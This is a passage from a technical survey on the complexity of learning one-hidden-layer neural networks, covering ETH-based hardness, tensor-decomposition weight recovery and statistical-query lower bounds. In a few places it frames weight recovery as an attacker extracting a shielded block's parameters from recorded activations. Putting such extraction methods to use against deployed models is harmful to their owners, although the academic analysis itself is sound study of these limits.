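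Two related assumptions also fail. Gap-ETH is the assumption that it takes exponential time even to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates a constant fraction of the clauses. The new algorithm can make this distinction because it solves 3-SAT exactly, and it takes less than exponential time. The other assumption, introduced by Goel and colleagues, is about the densest-subgraph problem, which asks for a given number of vertices with as many edges between them as possible. They assumed that even rough approximation takes exponential time on graphs where each vertex has a bounded number of edges. Such a graph with N vertices has at most a constant multiple of N edges, so we can write the problem as a 3-SAT formula with a number of variables proportional to N, which the new algorithm again solves in less than exponential time.

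The table lists the assumption behind each result. Here o(d) stands for any quantity that grows more slowly than d.

| What the theorem rules out | Source | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial time for one ReLU, inconsistent labels | Manurangsi and Reichman | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| Polynomial time for k ≥ 2 ReLUs, perfect fit exists | Goel and colleagues | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| Polynomial time with two inputs and growing width | Froese and Hertrich | P ≠ NP | Stands |
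| Fast learning from about log N examples | Blanc and colleagues | No fast randomised algorithms for NP | Stands |
| Time n^(o(d)) for one ReLU, inconsistent labels | Froese and colleagues | ETH | Support lost |
| Time n^(o(d)) for deciding whether four ReLUs fit perfectly | Froese and Hertrich | ETH | Support lost |
| Time 2^(o(1/ε)) for k ≥ 2 ReLUs, perfect fit exists | Goel and colleagues | Gap-ETH | Support lost |
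| Time 2^(o(1/ε²)) for one ReLU, inconsistent labels | Goel and colleagues | Densest-subgraph hypothesis | Support lost |
| Fast learning from a small constant times N examples | Blanc and colleagues | ETH for randomised algorithms | Support lost |

The bound for one ReLU with inconsistent labels had been the main evidence that proper learning of a single ReLU is slower than improper learning, which takes time 2^(O(1/ε)) times a polynomial in d. The W[1]-hardness proofs remain valid, but ETH was also one reason to believe that W[1]-hard problems are intractable. The refutation removes that reason but does not show that these problems are tractable.

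A lower bound may still be true even if the assumption used to prove it is false. The reductions turn logic and graph problems into training problems, not the other way round, so a faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't automatically give a faster way to train networks. The algorithm doesn't solve practical formulas faster either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

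## Recovering the weights by tensor decomposition

The hardness proofs for training rely on specially constructed inputs. When the inputs are Gaussian, a learner can often calculate the weights of a one-hidden-layer network without searching through activation patterns. It estimates a moment tensor, the array of averages of the output times polynomials in the input, and splits it into one term for each hidden unit. Between 2015 and 2021, several groups turned this idea into polynomial-time algorithms, all of which require the weight vectors to be linearly independent or to satisfy a weaker condition of the same kind. The October 2026 algorithms by Diakonikolas and colleagues and by Zheng need no such condition for networks with positive output weights.

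### The moment identity

The polynomials come from the Hermite tensors, which extend the Hermite polynomials to d dimensions. The degree-p Hermite tensor Hₚ(x) is an array with dᵖ entries. The first two are H₁(x) = x and H₂(x) = xxᵀ − I. The entry of H₃(x) at position (i, j, l) is xᵢxⱼxₗ, minus xᵢ if j = l, minus xⱼ if i = l, and minus xₗ if i = j.

We contract a tensor with a vector u by multiplying each entry by the coordinate of u that matches one of its indices, then summing over that index, which leaves a smaller tensor. Contracting Hₚ(x) with a unit vector u along all p indices gives the number √(p!) hₚ(u · x), where hₚ is the one-dimensional Hermite polynomial of degree p.

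Write w^⊗p for the array whose entries are all the products of p coordinates of w, so that w^⊗2 is the matrix wwᵀ. Take a network without biases, with weight vectors of length one and a nonlinearity σ whose Hermite coefficients are cₚ. For standard Gaussian inputs,

E[y Hₚ(x)] = √(p!) · cₚ · (a₁w₁^⊗p + … + aₖwₖ^⊗p).

The nonlinearity affects only the constant in front of the sum. Output noise that averages zero for every input does not affect the identity.

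*Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design* (Ge, Lee and Ma, 2017) derives such identities from a fact about correlated Gaussian variables. For a unit with weight vector w, let ρ = w · u. Then u · x = ρG + √(1 − ρ²) G′, where G = w · x and G′ are independent standard Gaussian variables. If we hold G fixed and average hₚ(u · x) over G′, we get ρᵖhₚ(G).

We can show this by expanding exp(tz − t²/2) in powers of t. The coefficient of tᵖ is a constant times hₚ(z). Setting z = u · x and averaging over G′ gives exp(ρtG − ρ²t²/2). This is the original function at z = G with t replaced by ρt, so the coefficient of tᵖ is multiplied by ρᵖ.

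Therefore, the average of σ(w · x) hₚ(u · x) is ρᵖ times the average of σ(G)hₚ(G), which is cₚ(w · u)ᵖ. Contracting w^⊗p with u p times also gives (w · u)ᵖ, so the two sides of the identity agree for every u. Since both sides are symmetric tensors, they are equal. Summing over the units gives the full identity.

For a ReLU without bias, the constant √(p!) · cₚ is 1/√(2π) at degree 2, zero at degree 3 and −1/√(2π) at degree 4. After the degree-2 matrix, the first tensor that contains any information is therefore the degree-4 tensor. Tanh is an odd function, so the even degrees vanish and degree 3 is available.

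### Why a matrix is not enough

Suppose w₁ = e₁ and w₂ = e₂, the first two coordinate directions, and both output weights are one. The degree-2 average is then proportional to e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ, which is the identity matrix on the plane containing the two vectors. Every other pair of perpendicular unit vectors in this plane gives the same matrix, for example (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The learner can find the plane from the matrix, but not the two directions. (A block with several outputs supplies several matrices, which can be enough.)

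The degree-4 tensor is proportional to e₁^⊗4 + e₂^⊗4. Contracting it twice with u = (0.8, 0.6) multiplies each term by (wᵢ · u)² and leaves a matrix:

0.64 e₁e₁ᵀ + 0.36 e₂e₂ᵀ = diag(0.64, 0.36).

The two eigenvalues differ, so the eigenvectors are unique up to sign and length, and they are the weight vectors e₁ and e₂. The rotated pair would give a different matrix, with rows (0.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.36). If u were halfway between e₁ and e₂, both terms would get the factor 0.5 and the result would again be a multiple of the identity. A random u avoids equal eigenvalues with probability one.

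Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are always perpendicular, so this method needs a correction when the weight vectors are not. The learner multiplies the contracted matrix by the inverse of the degree-2 matrix. Take w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (1, 0), and leave out the constants:

- The degree-2 matrix has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64).
- The contracted degree-4 matrix is w₁w₁ᵀ + 0.36 w₂w₂ᵀ, with rows (1.1296, 0.1728) and (0.1728, 0.2304).
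- The second matrix times the inverse of the first has rows (1, −0.48) and (0, 0.36).

The last matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0.36, and its eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the two weight vectors.

In general, let W be the d × k matrix whose columns are the weight vectors wᵢ. The degree-2 matrix is WAWᵀ, where A is diagonal and contains the output weights. The contracted matrix is WADWᵀ, where D is diagonal and contains the numbers (wᵢ · u)². If the columns of W are linearly independent, multiplying the contracted matrix by the pseudo-inverse of the degree-2 matrix gives WDW⁺, where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W. The eigenvectors of WDW⁺ with nonzero eigenvalues are the wᵢ. The output weights cancel, so they can have either sign. This procedure is a version of Jennrich's algorithm, which dates from 1970.

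Once the directions are known, the degree-2 matrix gives linear equations for the output weights. The even-degree moments are the same for wᵢ and −wᵢ, so the signs have to come from the average E[yx] = (a₁w₁ + … + aₖwₖ)/2. It determines them because, when the weight vectors are linearly independent, only one choice of signs gives this sum. This argument doesn't apply to the earlier example of two three-unit networks that compute the same function, because the weight vectors there add up to zero and so are not linearly independent.

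The learner does not have to store the whole degree-4 tensor, which has 69 billion entries for d = 512. With s = u · x, the contracted matrix is the average of y times

(s² − 1)(xxᵀ − I) − 2s(xuᵀ + uxᵀ) + 2uuᵀ,

which is only a d × d matrix for each example.

### Known input densities other than the Gaussian

Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar (2015), in *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity*, extended the idea to any smooth input density p(x) that the learner knows. In place of the Hermite tensor they use the score function, which for degree 3 is −∇³p(x)/p(x). Here ∇³ is the array of all third derivatives. Integrating by parts three times moves the derivatives from the density to the network:

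E[y · S₃(x)] = E[∇³f(x)].

Each derivative of σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ) with respect to x produces a factor of wᵢ, so the right-hand side is a weighted sum of the tensors wᵢ^⊗3. For a Gaussian density, the score functions are the Hermite tensors.

Their algorithm first averages y · S₃(x) over the examples. It transforms the resulting tensor so that its components become perpendicular, then finds them by power iteration. Each power iteration starts from a random vector u, and each step contracts the tensor twice with u, rescales the result to length one, and replaces u with it. The algorithm then estimates each bias from the phase of a Fourier average, since shifting a function changes the phase of its Fourier transform. Finally, it fits the output weights by linear regression.

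The number of examples depends on the singular values σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σₖ of W. The first and last are the largest and smallest factors by which W can stretch a vector of k coefficients, and σₖ is zero exactly when the weight vectors are linearly dependent. For Gaussian inputs and a prediction error of ε, the main term of the bound is

n ≈ (k d³/ε) · σ₁²/σₖ⁶.

With 512 inputs, d³ alone is 134 million. The theorem also requires the third derivative to have a nonzero average, which excludes the bias-free ReLU. It further assumes σ(z) = 1 − σ(−z), which holds for the sigmoid.

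For an attacker, the larger obstacle may be finding the input density. Janzamin and colleagues had in mind settings such as designed experiments, where the learner controls the input distribution. An attacker who records activations has to estimate their density, which is hard in general. The attacker can't just use the Hermite tensors, because the moment identity fails when the inputs aren't standard Gaussian. Gaussian inputs with a different covariance are easy to handle, since the learner can estimate the covariance and rescale the inputs.

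### A rough estimate followed by gradient descent

Averages converge slowly. Their error shrinks as 1/√n, so each additional correct digit of the weights takes a hundred times as many examples. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks*, therefore used the tensor only to find a starting point for gradient descent. They also reduced the dependence on dimension from d³ to d. Their procedure has five steps:

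1. Estimate the degree-2 matrix and find its k leading eigenvectors, which approximately span the same space as the weight vectors. (If this matrix is zero, as for tanh, use a contracted higher tensor instead.)
2. Estimate a third-order tensor within this k-dimensional space. For ReLU, this is the degree-4 tensor contracted once with a random vector.
3. Decompose the small tensor and map its components back to d dimensions.
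4. Find the lengths and signs of the weight vectors by solving linear equations.
5. Run gradient descent on the squared error from this starting point.

With k = 64 and d = 512, the tensor in step 2 has 262,144 entries instead of 134 million. Up to logarithmic factors, the first four steps need a number of examples proportional to d times a polynomial in k and the condition number κ = σ₁/σₖ.

Gradient descent works from there because the squared error, as a function of the hidden weights, curves upward in every direction near the true weights, so each step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error. Without noise, the total number of examples is d log(1/ε) times a polynomial in k, log d and a second measure of conditioning, λ = σ₁σ₂⋯σₖ/σₖᵏ, so ten digits of accuracy require only about twice as many examples as five.

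The complete guarantee covers smooth nonlinearities such as the squared ReLU, but not the ReLU itself, whose kink breaks the convergence proof. It also requires a fresh batch of examples for every gradient step. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks via Gradient Descent*, removed both restrictions for ReLU networks whose output weights are all one. They proved that gradient descent from a good starting point converges if n is at least a constant times

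(λ⁴κ¹⁰k⁹d/σₖ²) · (‖W‖² + ν²) · log(λκkd/σₖ),

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and ν measures the noise. The guaranteed squared error in the weights falls in proportion to d/n. This term does not disappear when ν is zero, so the theorem is weaker than that of Zhong and colleagues for clean outputs.

Both groups tested their methods on networks with five hidden units and κ = 2. Zhong and colleagues varied d from 10 to 100 and n from 1,000 to 10,000, and found that the number of examples needed for reliable recovery was roughly proportional to d. Zhang and colleagues found the same scaling for ReLU. In their comparison with ten inputs and 5,000 examples, gradient descent also converged from random starting weights, but more slowly at first. In a similar test with the squared ReLU, Zhong and colleagues found that gradient descent failed when both layers started with random weights.

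More recent work avoids the tensor step for many targets. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) proves that gradient descent can train a two-layer network, one layer at a time, to learn generic functions that depend on a Gaussian input only through its projections onto hidden directions. The prediction error vanishes with about d examples and d² time, up to logarithmic factors. The first layer must train for more than a constant number of steps to achieve this efficiency.

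### Ordinary regression as a tensor problem

The moment identity also explains what ordinary regression is doing. Suppose the learner fits a network with unit weight vectors v₁, …, vₖ and output weights α₁, …, αₖ. Ge and colleagues showed that for Gaussian inputs its prediction error equals the sum over all degrees p of

cₚ² · ‖(a₁w₁^⊗p + … + aₖwₖ^⊗p) − (α₁v₁^⊗p + … + αₖvₖ^⊗p)‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. Minimising the squared error therefore means decomposing the tensors of every degree at once, with the same vectors in each.

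The sum can have local minima that are not the solution. In simulations by Ge and colleagues, stochastic gradient descent on a ReLU network as wide as the target did not reach the true weights, even with unlimited fresh examples, no noise and perpendicular weight vectors. Gradient descent succeeded when they replaced the learner's nonlinearity with c₂h₂ + c₄h₄, which keeps only the terms of degree 2 and 4, but they could not prove that it always would.

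Ge and colleagues then designed a different objective. It penalizes any two of the learner's vectors that overlap with the same wᵢ, gives a smaller reward for each vector that lines up closely with some wᵢ, and includes a term that keeps the vectors near length one. The learner can estimate the overlaps without knowing the wᵢ, by averaging y times polynomials of degree 4 in x. They proved that if the weight vectors are perpendicular, every local minimum of this objective gives the true weight vectors, up to order, sign and a small error in length. After a suitable transformation, the result extends to any linearly independent weight vectors. The proof requires positive output weights and a polynomial number of examples, but they do not specify the exponent.

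### Biases and output weights of either sign

Real layers usually have biases, and these can remove terms from the tensors. Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations*, calculated the coefficient of wᵢ^⊗p for a ReLU unit with bias bᵢ. With φ for the standard Gaussian density, the first few are:

- degree 2: aᵢφ(bᵢ)
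- degree 3: −aᵢbᵢφ(bᵢ)
- degree 4: aᵢ(bᵢ² − 1)φ(bᵢ)

The degree-3 tensor omits units with bias 0, and the degree-4 tensor omits units with bias 1 or −1. No unit is missing from both, because for every bias b at least one of |b| and |b² − 1| is 0.618 or more.

The algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues therefore decomposes both tensors, merges the two lists of directions and deletes duplicates. It then solves linear equations for each unit's coefficients in the degree-2 and degree-3 tensors. The degree-3 coefficient divided by the degree-2 coefficient is −bᵢ, and the output weight follows from the degree-2 coefficient. The degree-1 average determines the signs. The output weights can be positive or negative, as long as none is too close to zero.

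Units with very large biases are an exception. A ReLU with bias 5 is active on all but one in 3.5 million Gaussian inputs, so in a smaller data set it looks like a linear function. If there are several such units, the data determine only the sum of their linear functions. Awasthi and colleagues therefore fit one linear function to everything the recovered units do not explain. The resulting predictor has at most two more hidden units than the target and a small prediction error, although some of the original weights remain unknown.

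The table compares the guarantees for linearly independent weight vectors. These guarantees do not depend on any hardness assumption, so they still hold after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

| Source | Nonlinearity | Output weights | Examples, as a function of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janzamin and colleagues, 2015 | Sigmoid and similar, with biases | Nonzero | d³ |
| Zhong and colleagues, 2017 | Squared ReLU and similar, no biases | Nonzero | d, up to logarithms |
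| Ge and colleagues, 2017 | ReLU and others with c₄ ≠ 0, no biases | Positive | Unspecified polynomial |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2018 | ReLU, no biases | All equal to one | d, up to logarithms |
| Awasthi and colleagues, 2021 | ReLU with biases | Nonzero | Unspecified polynomial |

### What nearly parallel weights cost

Two unit vectors at an angle θ are linearly independent for any θ between 0° and 180°, but recovery becomes more sensitive to sampling error as θ approaches 0°. The smaller nonzero eigenvalue of w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ is 1 − cos θ, which is 0.015 at 10° and 0.00015 at 1°. The learner has to invert this matrix, so its sampling error must be well below that eigenvalue. Because the error shrinks as 1/√n, this step alone needs about 10,000 times as many examples at 1° as at 10°.

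The proved bounds grow much faster. For two unit vectors, κ and λ both equal 1/tan(θ/2), and σ₂² is 1 − cos θ. The middle columns of the table show the factors σ₁²/σ₂⁶ from Janzamin and colleagues' bound and λ⁴κ¹⁰/σ₂² from Zhang and colleagues' bound. The last column shows what happens if we replace ReLU(w₁ · x) + ReLU(w₂ · x) with the single unit ReLU((w₁ + w₂) · x) instead of trying to separate the two units.

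| Angle | κ | Factor, Janzamin and colleagues | Factor, Zhang and colleagues | Error of the merged unit, relative to the target's average square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 14% |
| 60° | 1.7 | 12 | 4,400 | 3.6% |
| 10° | 11 | 570,000 | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 0.014% |
| 1° | 115 | 6 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10³² | 0.000014% |

The merged unit is exact when both units are active or both are inactive, and only slightly wrong on other inputs. Predicting the outputs therefore depends least on recovering the weights in the cases where recovery is hardest.

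With more units, λ can be large even if no two weight vectors are close. If all singular values are 1 except the last, which is 1/2, then κ is 2 but λ is 2ᵏ⁻¹. Zhong and colleagues point out that λ can be exponential in k. Random weights can also give a large λ. For 64 random directions in 512 dimensions, κ is about 2, but λ is typically in the tens of billions, and the bound of Zhang and colleagues contains its fourth power. The theorem shows how the number of examples scales with d for a fixed, well-conditioned set of weights, but it is far too loose for an attacker to work out how many examples to record, or for a defender to work out how many are safe.

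### More hidden units than inputs

The methods above need the weight vectors to be linearly independent, so they work only up to k = d. But feed-forward blocks in language models usually have more hidden units than inputs. Higher-degree tensors allow larger k, because the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ can be linearly independent even when the vectors wᵢ are not. Up to d(d + 1)/2 of these matrices can be linearly independent, or 131,328 when d = 512.

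Awasthi and colleagues proved that their method works in this regime if it uses tensors up to degree 6. The weights can be arbitrary before a small random perturbation moves them out of any special position, and k can be up to 99% of d(d + 1)/2. With higher degrees, k can grow as any fixed power of d. The signs of the weight vectors may be ambiguous, but a wrong sign changes the output only by a linear function, which a final regression corrects. The computation required is polynomial in d, but the exponent increases with the degree, and a full degree-6 tensor for d = 512 has about 10¹⁶ entries.

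If higher degrees aren't available, there is evidence that the problem becomes hard. Mondelli and Montanari (2018), in *On the Connection Between Learning Two-Layer Neural Networks and Tensor Decomposition*, studied targets with the cubic nonlinearity

σ(t) = α₀ + α₁t + α₃t³,

output weights of one, and random weight vectors of length one, which they centred so that their sum is close to zero. The linear part of such a target almost cancels, and there is no quadratic part. All the information about the individual units is in the tensor w₁^⊗3 + … + wₖ^⊗3.

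The best known algorithms for decomposing random tensors of this kind work up to about k = d^(3/2). Mondelli and Montanari conjecture that for k ≥ d^(3/2+δ), with any fixed δ > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can find even one vector with a noticeable overlap with some wᵢ. Assuming this, they prove a result for

d^(3/2+δ) ≤ k ≤ d^(2−δ).

In this range, any polynomial-time learner that outputs a network of the same form and width predicts barely better than always guessing the average output. More examples do not help, because the theorem holds even if the learner knows every average exactly. If the learner's vectors all have small overlaps with the true ones, its predictions are barely better than that guess, and finding a larger overlap in polynomial time would contradict the conjecture. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis would not affect this argument, because the conjecture concerns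 only polynomial time.

The theorem does not contradict the result of Awasthi and colleagues. A cubic nonlinearity's Hermite coefficients are zero above degree 3, but the ReLU's are nonzero at every even degree, so a learner can use a higher-order tensor for a ReLU network.

The restriction to networks of the same form is also essential. The target is a polynomial of degree 3 in x, so an improper learner can ignore the hidden units and solve linear equations for the polynomial's coefficients. With d = 100, the hard range is about 1,000 to 10,000 units, but the polynomial has only 176,851 coefficients. About that many noise-free examples determine it exactly, so the learner can predict every output without finding any weight vectors.

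Mondelli and Montanari also ran stochastic gradient descent on targets with the nonlinearity tanh(5t/2), which is not a polynomial. They used 50 inputs, 5 million examples, and 50, 350 or 2,500 hidden units. As the number of units grew, both the recovered weights and the predictions became less accurate.

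## Lower bounds for algorithms that use only averages

Tensor methods learn about a target network by averaging its output times a polynomial in the input. Gradient descent on the squared error also learns about the target from averages of its output times some function of the input. We can therefore prove limits for both by asking what any algorithm could achieve if it received only such averages, each with a small error. These limits don't depend on P ≠ NP or any similar assumption, so refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect them. But they don't apply to algorithms that use the data in other ways, including some very simple ones.

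### The query models and gradient descent

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query (SQ) model in the 1990s. In this model, the learner receives approximate averages and never sees an example. It chooses a function φ(x, y) of an input and its output, together with a tolerance τ, and receives a number within τ of the average E[φ(x, y)]. The error can be any value up to τ, including the most misleading one.

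The correlational statistical query (CSQ) model allows only queries of the form y · g(x), where x is the input and y is the output. The learner chooses g, but it can't square the output or compare it with a threshold. The model also limits the size of g, for example by requiring E[g(x)²] ≤ 1. Otherwise the learner could make the tolerance irrelevant by multiplying g by a large enough number.

An average over n examples typically has an error of about 1/√n, so an answer with tolerance τ requires about 1/τ² examples. A tolerance of 0.001 takes about a million examples.

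Suppose a learner trains a predictor h by gradient descent. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the weights of h is

∇E[(h(x) − y)²] = 2E[h(x)∇h(x)] − 2E[y∇h(x)].

The first average does not involve the target's outputs, so the learner can compute it if it knows the input distribution. Each entry of the second average is a correlational query in which g is the derivative of h with respect to one weight, so one step on a network with 33,000 weights uses 33,000 queries. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, point out that gradients can be computed from such queries for any architecture, so training a much wider network than the target does not avoid the lower bounds.

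If each step uses a fresh batch of n examples, the batch average is close to an answer with tolerance 1/√n. The match is imperfect because sampling errors are random, while the model's errors can be the worst possible, but it is closest when the learner also adds random noise to each gradient. Stochastic gradient descent on single examples does not fit the model. Abbe and Sandon showed in 2020 that, with a specially built network, it can imitate every polynomial-time learning algorithm, so a lower bound for it that needs no assumptions would prove P ≠ NP.

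### Why uncorrelated targets are hard to tell apart

Suppose a class contains N functions, each with average square 1, and the product of any two averages zero. Imagine that the learner receives the answer zero to every query. This answer is valid for a target f unless E[f(x)g(x)] is larger than τ in absolute value. For uncorrelated functions, Bessel's inequality states that

E[f₁(x)g(x)]² + … + E[f_N(x)g(x)]² ≤ E[g(x)²] ≤ 1.

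Each target that the answer excludes contributes more than τ² to this sum, so one query excludes fewer than 1/τ² targets. At least two targets fit all the answers until the learner has made about Nτ² queries. The average squared difference between these two targets is 2, so no predictor has an error below 1/2 on both. With 10¹² targets and a tolerance of 0.001, for example, the learner needs about a million queries.

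The argument also works for targets that are only nearly uncorrelated. If every pair has a correlation of at most γ, and τ² > γ, one query excludes at most 2/(τ² − γ) of them. The learner then has to make very many queries or reduce the tolerance to about √γ, which takes about 1/γ examples per query.

### Alternating signs in a hidden plane

To apply this principle, we need many small networks that are nearly uncorrelated. Two groups independently found such families in June 2020. *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2020) uses k weight vectors of length one, equally spaced around a circle in a single plane, with output weights that alternate between 1 and −1. For ReLU networks we take k to be a multiple of 4, because for other even values above 2 the units cancel completely.

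With k = 8, the directions are 45° apart. The four units along the axes have output weight 1, and the four along the diagonals have output weight −1. Opposite units combine into absolute values, so the network is

f(x) = |x₁| + |x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|/√2 − |x₁ − x₂|/√2.

The table compares what the two groups of units contribute to the averages that a tensor method would estimate, leaving out the ReLU's constants.

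| Degree | Quantity | Axis units | Diagonal units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of units | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | Sum of w | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Sum of wwᵀ | 2I | 2I | 0 |
| 3 | None, since the ReLU's coefficient is zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Sum of (w · u)⁴ for u = (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The lowest-degree average that contains any information therefore has degree 4. The cancellation also makes the output small. The average of f squared is about 0.117, but it would be about 13 if the same eight units had positive output weights.

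For general k, all averages below degree k/2 are zero. Rotating the plane by 360°/k moves every unit onto a neighbour with the opposite sign, so it changes f to −f. Around any circle centred at the origin, f can therefore contain only waves with k/2, 3k/2, 5k/2, … cycles. A polynomial of degree below k/2 contains only waves with fewer than k/2 cycles, and the product of two waves with different numbers of cycles averages to zero, so f is uncorrelated with every such polynomial.

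Next, we hide the plane among the d input dimensions by choosing perpendicular unit vectors u and v and replacing x₁ and x₂ with u · x and v · x. For two such planes, let ρ be the largest cosine between a vector in one and a vector in the other. The degree-m parts of the two networks have correlation at most ρᵐ. Both networks have only parts of degree k/2 or higher, so their correlation is at most ρ^(k/2).

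Random planes in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With 512 inputs, ρ is typically about 0.08, which limits the correlation to about 4 × 10⁻⁵ for k = 8 and about 10⁻³⁵ for k = 64. Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues used a family whose number of planes grows exponentially in a power of d, with every pair nearly perpendicular. They concluded that a CSQ algorithm that learns every one-hidden-layer ReLU network of width k to a small constant error, relative to the target's average square, needs one of two things:

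- a query with tolerance d^(−Ω(k)), which takes d^(Ω(k)) examples to answer
- 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries

Ω(k) means at least a constant multiple of k. For any fixed width, the first quantity is polynomial in d, but the exponent grows with the width. In their October 2026 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues cite an algorithm for output weights of either sign that takes time (dk/ε)^(O(k)), so the exponent in the lower bound is correct up to a constant factor.

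### Exactly uncorrelated networks

The family of Goel, Gollakota and colleagues has a simpler proof but gives a weaker bound. They choose a set S of s input coordinates and use k = 2ˢ hidden units, one for each way of assigning a sign to every coordinate in S. The signs, divided by √s, are the unit's weights, and the product of the signs is its output weight. With s = 2 and S = {1, 2}, the network is

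f(x) = (|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/√2,

which is the four-unit alternating network turned by 45°.

If we reverse the sign of one input coordinate in S, the network's output changes sign. If T is a different set of the same size, some coordinate is in S but not in T. Reversing that coordinate changes the sign of the S network's output but not the T network's, so the product of the two outputs changes sign. The reversal doesn't change the Gaussian distribution, so the average of the product equals its own negative and must be zero.

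There are about dˢ/s! such sets, where s is the base-2 logarithm of k. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues therefore obtain a lower bound of d^(Ω(log k)) queries, even with tolerances as small as d^(−Ω(log k)). If the width k is a fixed power of d, this bound exceeds every polynomial in d. It is less restrictive at moderate sizes. With 512 inputs and 64 units, the family has about 2.4 × 10¹³ members, so a learner with tolerance 0.001 needs at least 24 million queries. Gradient descent on a network with 33,000 weights makes that many queries in about 740 steps.

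They also trained networks on targets from this family with 14 inputs. For a target with 256 ReLUs, they used a network with 1,280 ReLUs, 20,481 parameters and 6,000 training examples. The training error fell almost to zero while the test error stayed high. This agrees with the theorem, but the network had more than three times as many parameters as examples, so the experiment does not show whether the failure came from too little data or too little computing time. With 14 inputs the family has only 3,003 members, so a learner that knew the construction could try them all.

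### Why positive output weights escape

Both constructions need negative output weights. With positive weights, the degree-2 average is a positive multiple of a₁w₁w₁ᵀ + … + aₖwₖwₖᵀ. The terms of this sum cannot cancel, because in any direction u it equals a₁(w₁ · u)² + … + aₖ(wₖ · u)², which is zero only if u is orthogonal to every wᵢ. For the eight-unit network with all signs made positive, the sum is four times the identity on the hidden plane and zero in directions orthogonal to it, so the learner can recover the plane from the average.

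Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues used this matrix in an algorithm for networks with positive output weights. The algorithm also fits the CSQ model and runs in polynomial time for widths up to about √(log d), so they proved that positive weights are easier to learn than general ones within this model. The October 2026 polynomial-time algorithm for networks of any width with positive output weights can also run on correlational queries alone. The lower bounds therefore rule out extending it directly to output weights of either sign, as Diakonikolas and colleagues note.

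The tensor methods that allow negative output weights avoid the bound in another way. They require the weight vectors, or low-order tensors built from them, to be linearly independent. The alternating family does not meet this requirement because all k of its weight vectors lie in one plane.

### Squaring the outputs

A learner that squares the outputs can find the hidden plane easily. If we scale an alternating network so that its average square is 1, then

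E[y²(xxᵀ − I)] = P,

where P is the matrix that projects onto the plane. The reason is that the output is proportional to the length r of the input's projection onto the plane, times a factor that depends only on the projection's angle. Inputs with large outputs, positive or negative, therefore tend to have long projections. For Gaussian inputs, r is independent of the angle, E[r²] = 2 and E[r⁴] = 8. This gives E[y²r²] = 4, compared with 2 if y² and r² were unrelated. The excess of 2 is shared equally between the two directions of the plane by symmetry, and directions outside the plane have no excess.

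This identity holds for every width in the family. Estimating the matrix accurately enough takes polynomially many examples, and the remaining task is a regression with only two inputs. Independent noise in the outputs makes the estimate less precise but does not change the identity.

The same calculation finds S in the other family, where E[y²(xᵢ² − 1)] is 2/s if coordinate i belongs to S and zero otherwise, so d queries are enough. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues recognised that finding a family of uncorrelated functions isn't enough by itself to rule out all SQ algorithms for numerical outputs. Their example was a class of Hermite polynomials, which algorithms using other kinds of query can learn much faster than any CSQ algorithm.

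Vempala and Wilmes (2018), in *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, gave a more extreme example. It uses N functions, any two of which agree only on a set of inputs with probability zero. We assign the functions evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. Because the outputs are exact, almost every pair (x, y) identifies the target, so we can define a query whose value on the pair is the target's number. The learner keeps the candidates whose numbers are within τ of the answer, renumbers them in the same way, and asks again. With a tolerance of 0.01, each query leaves about one candidate in 50, so eight queries can identify one of 10¹³ functions. This is not a practical algorithm, because computing the value of such a query may require searching the whole list. But when the outputs are exact and any two members of a class differ on almost every input, we can't prove the class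 is hard by counting unrestricted queries. Other noise-free classes can still be hard for every SQ algorithm. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues proved this for networks with two hidden layers.

The lower bound of Goel, Gollakota and colleagues covers all SQ algorithms when the labels are yes-or-no. Each label y is 1 or −1, drawn at random with an average that depends on the network's output. Any function of the input x and the label y then has the form A(x) + yB(x), so every query is a correlational query plus a part that ignores the label. This argument does not apply to an attacker who records the numerical activations of a shielded block, because those can take more than two values.

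### Bounds that allow some functions of the output

Some models between CSQ and unrestricted queries allow other functions of the output, as long as they are smooth. In 2017, Song, Vempala, Wilmes and Xie proved a lower bound for such a model, for networks of sigmoid units. Their queries can depend on the output through any Lipschitz function, meaning that the query's value changes at most in proportion to the change in the output. If the units have steepness L, the number of queries needed is exponential in d.

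Later papers describe two main restrictions on the bound. First, it applies only to tolerances above about 1/(L²d), which a learner can reach by averaging about L⁴d² examples, or about 260,000 when L = 1 and d = 512. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues note that the result therefore can't rule out gradient descent with large batches. Second, Vempala and Wilmes note that the construction uses weights and biases whose size grows without limit as d increases.

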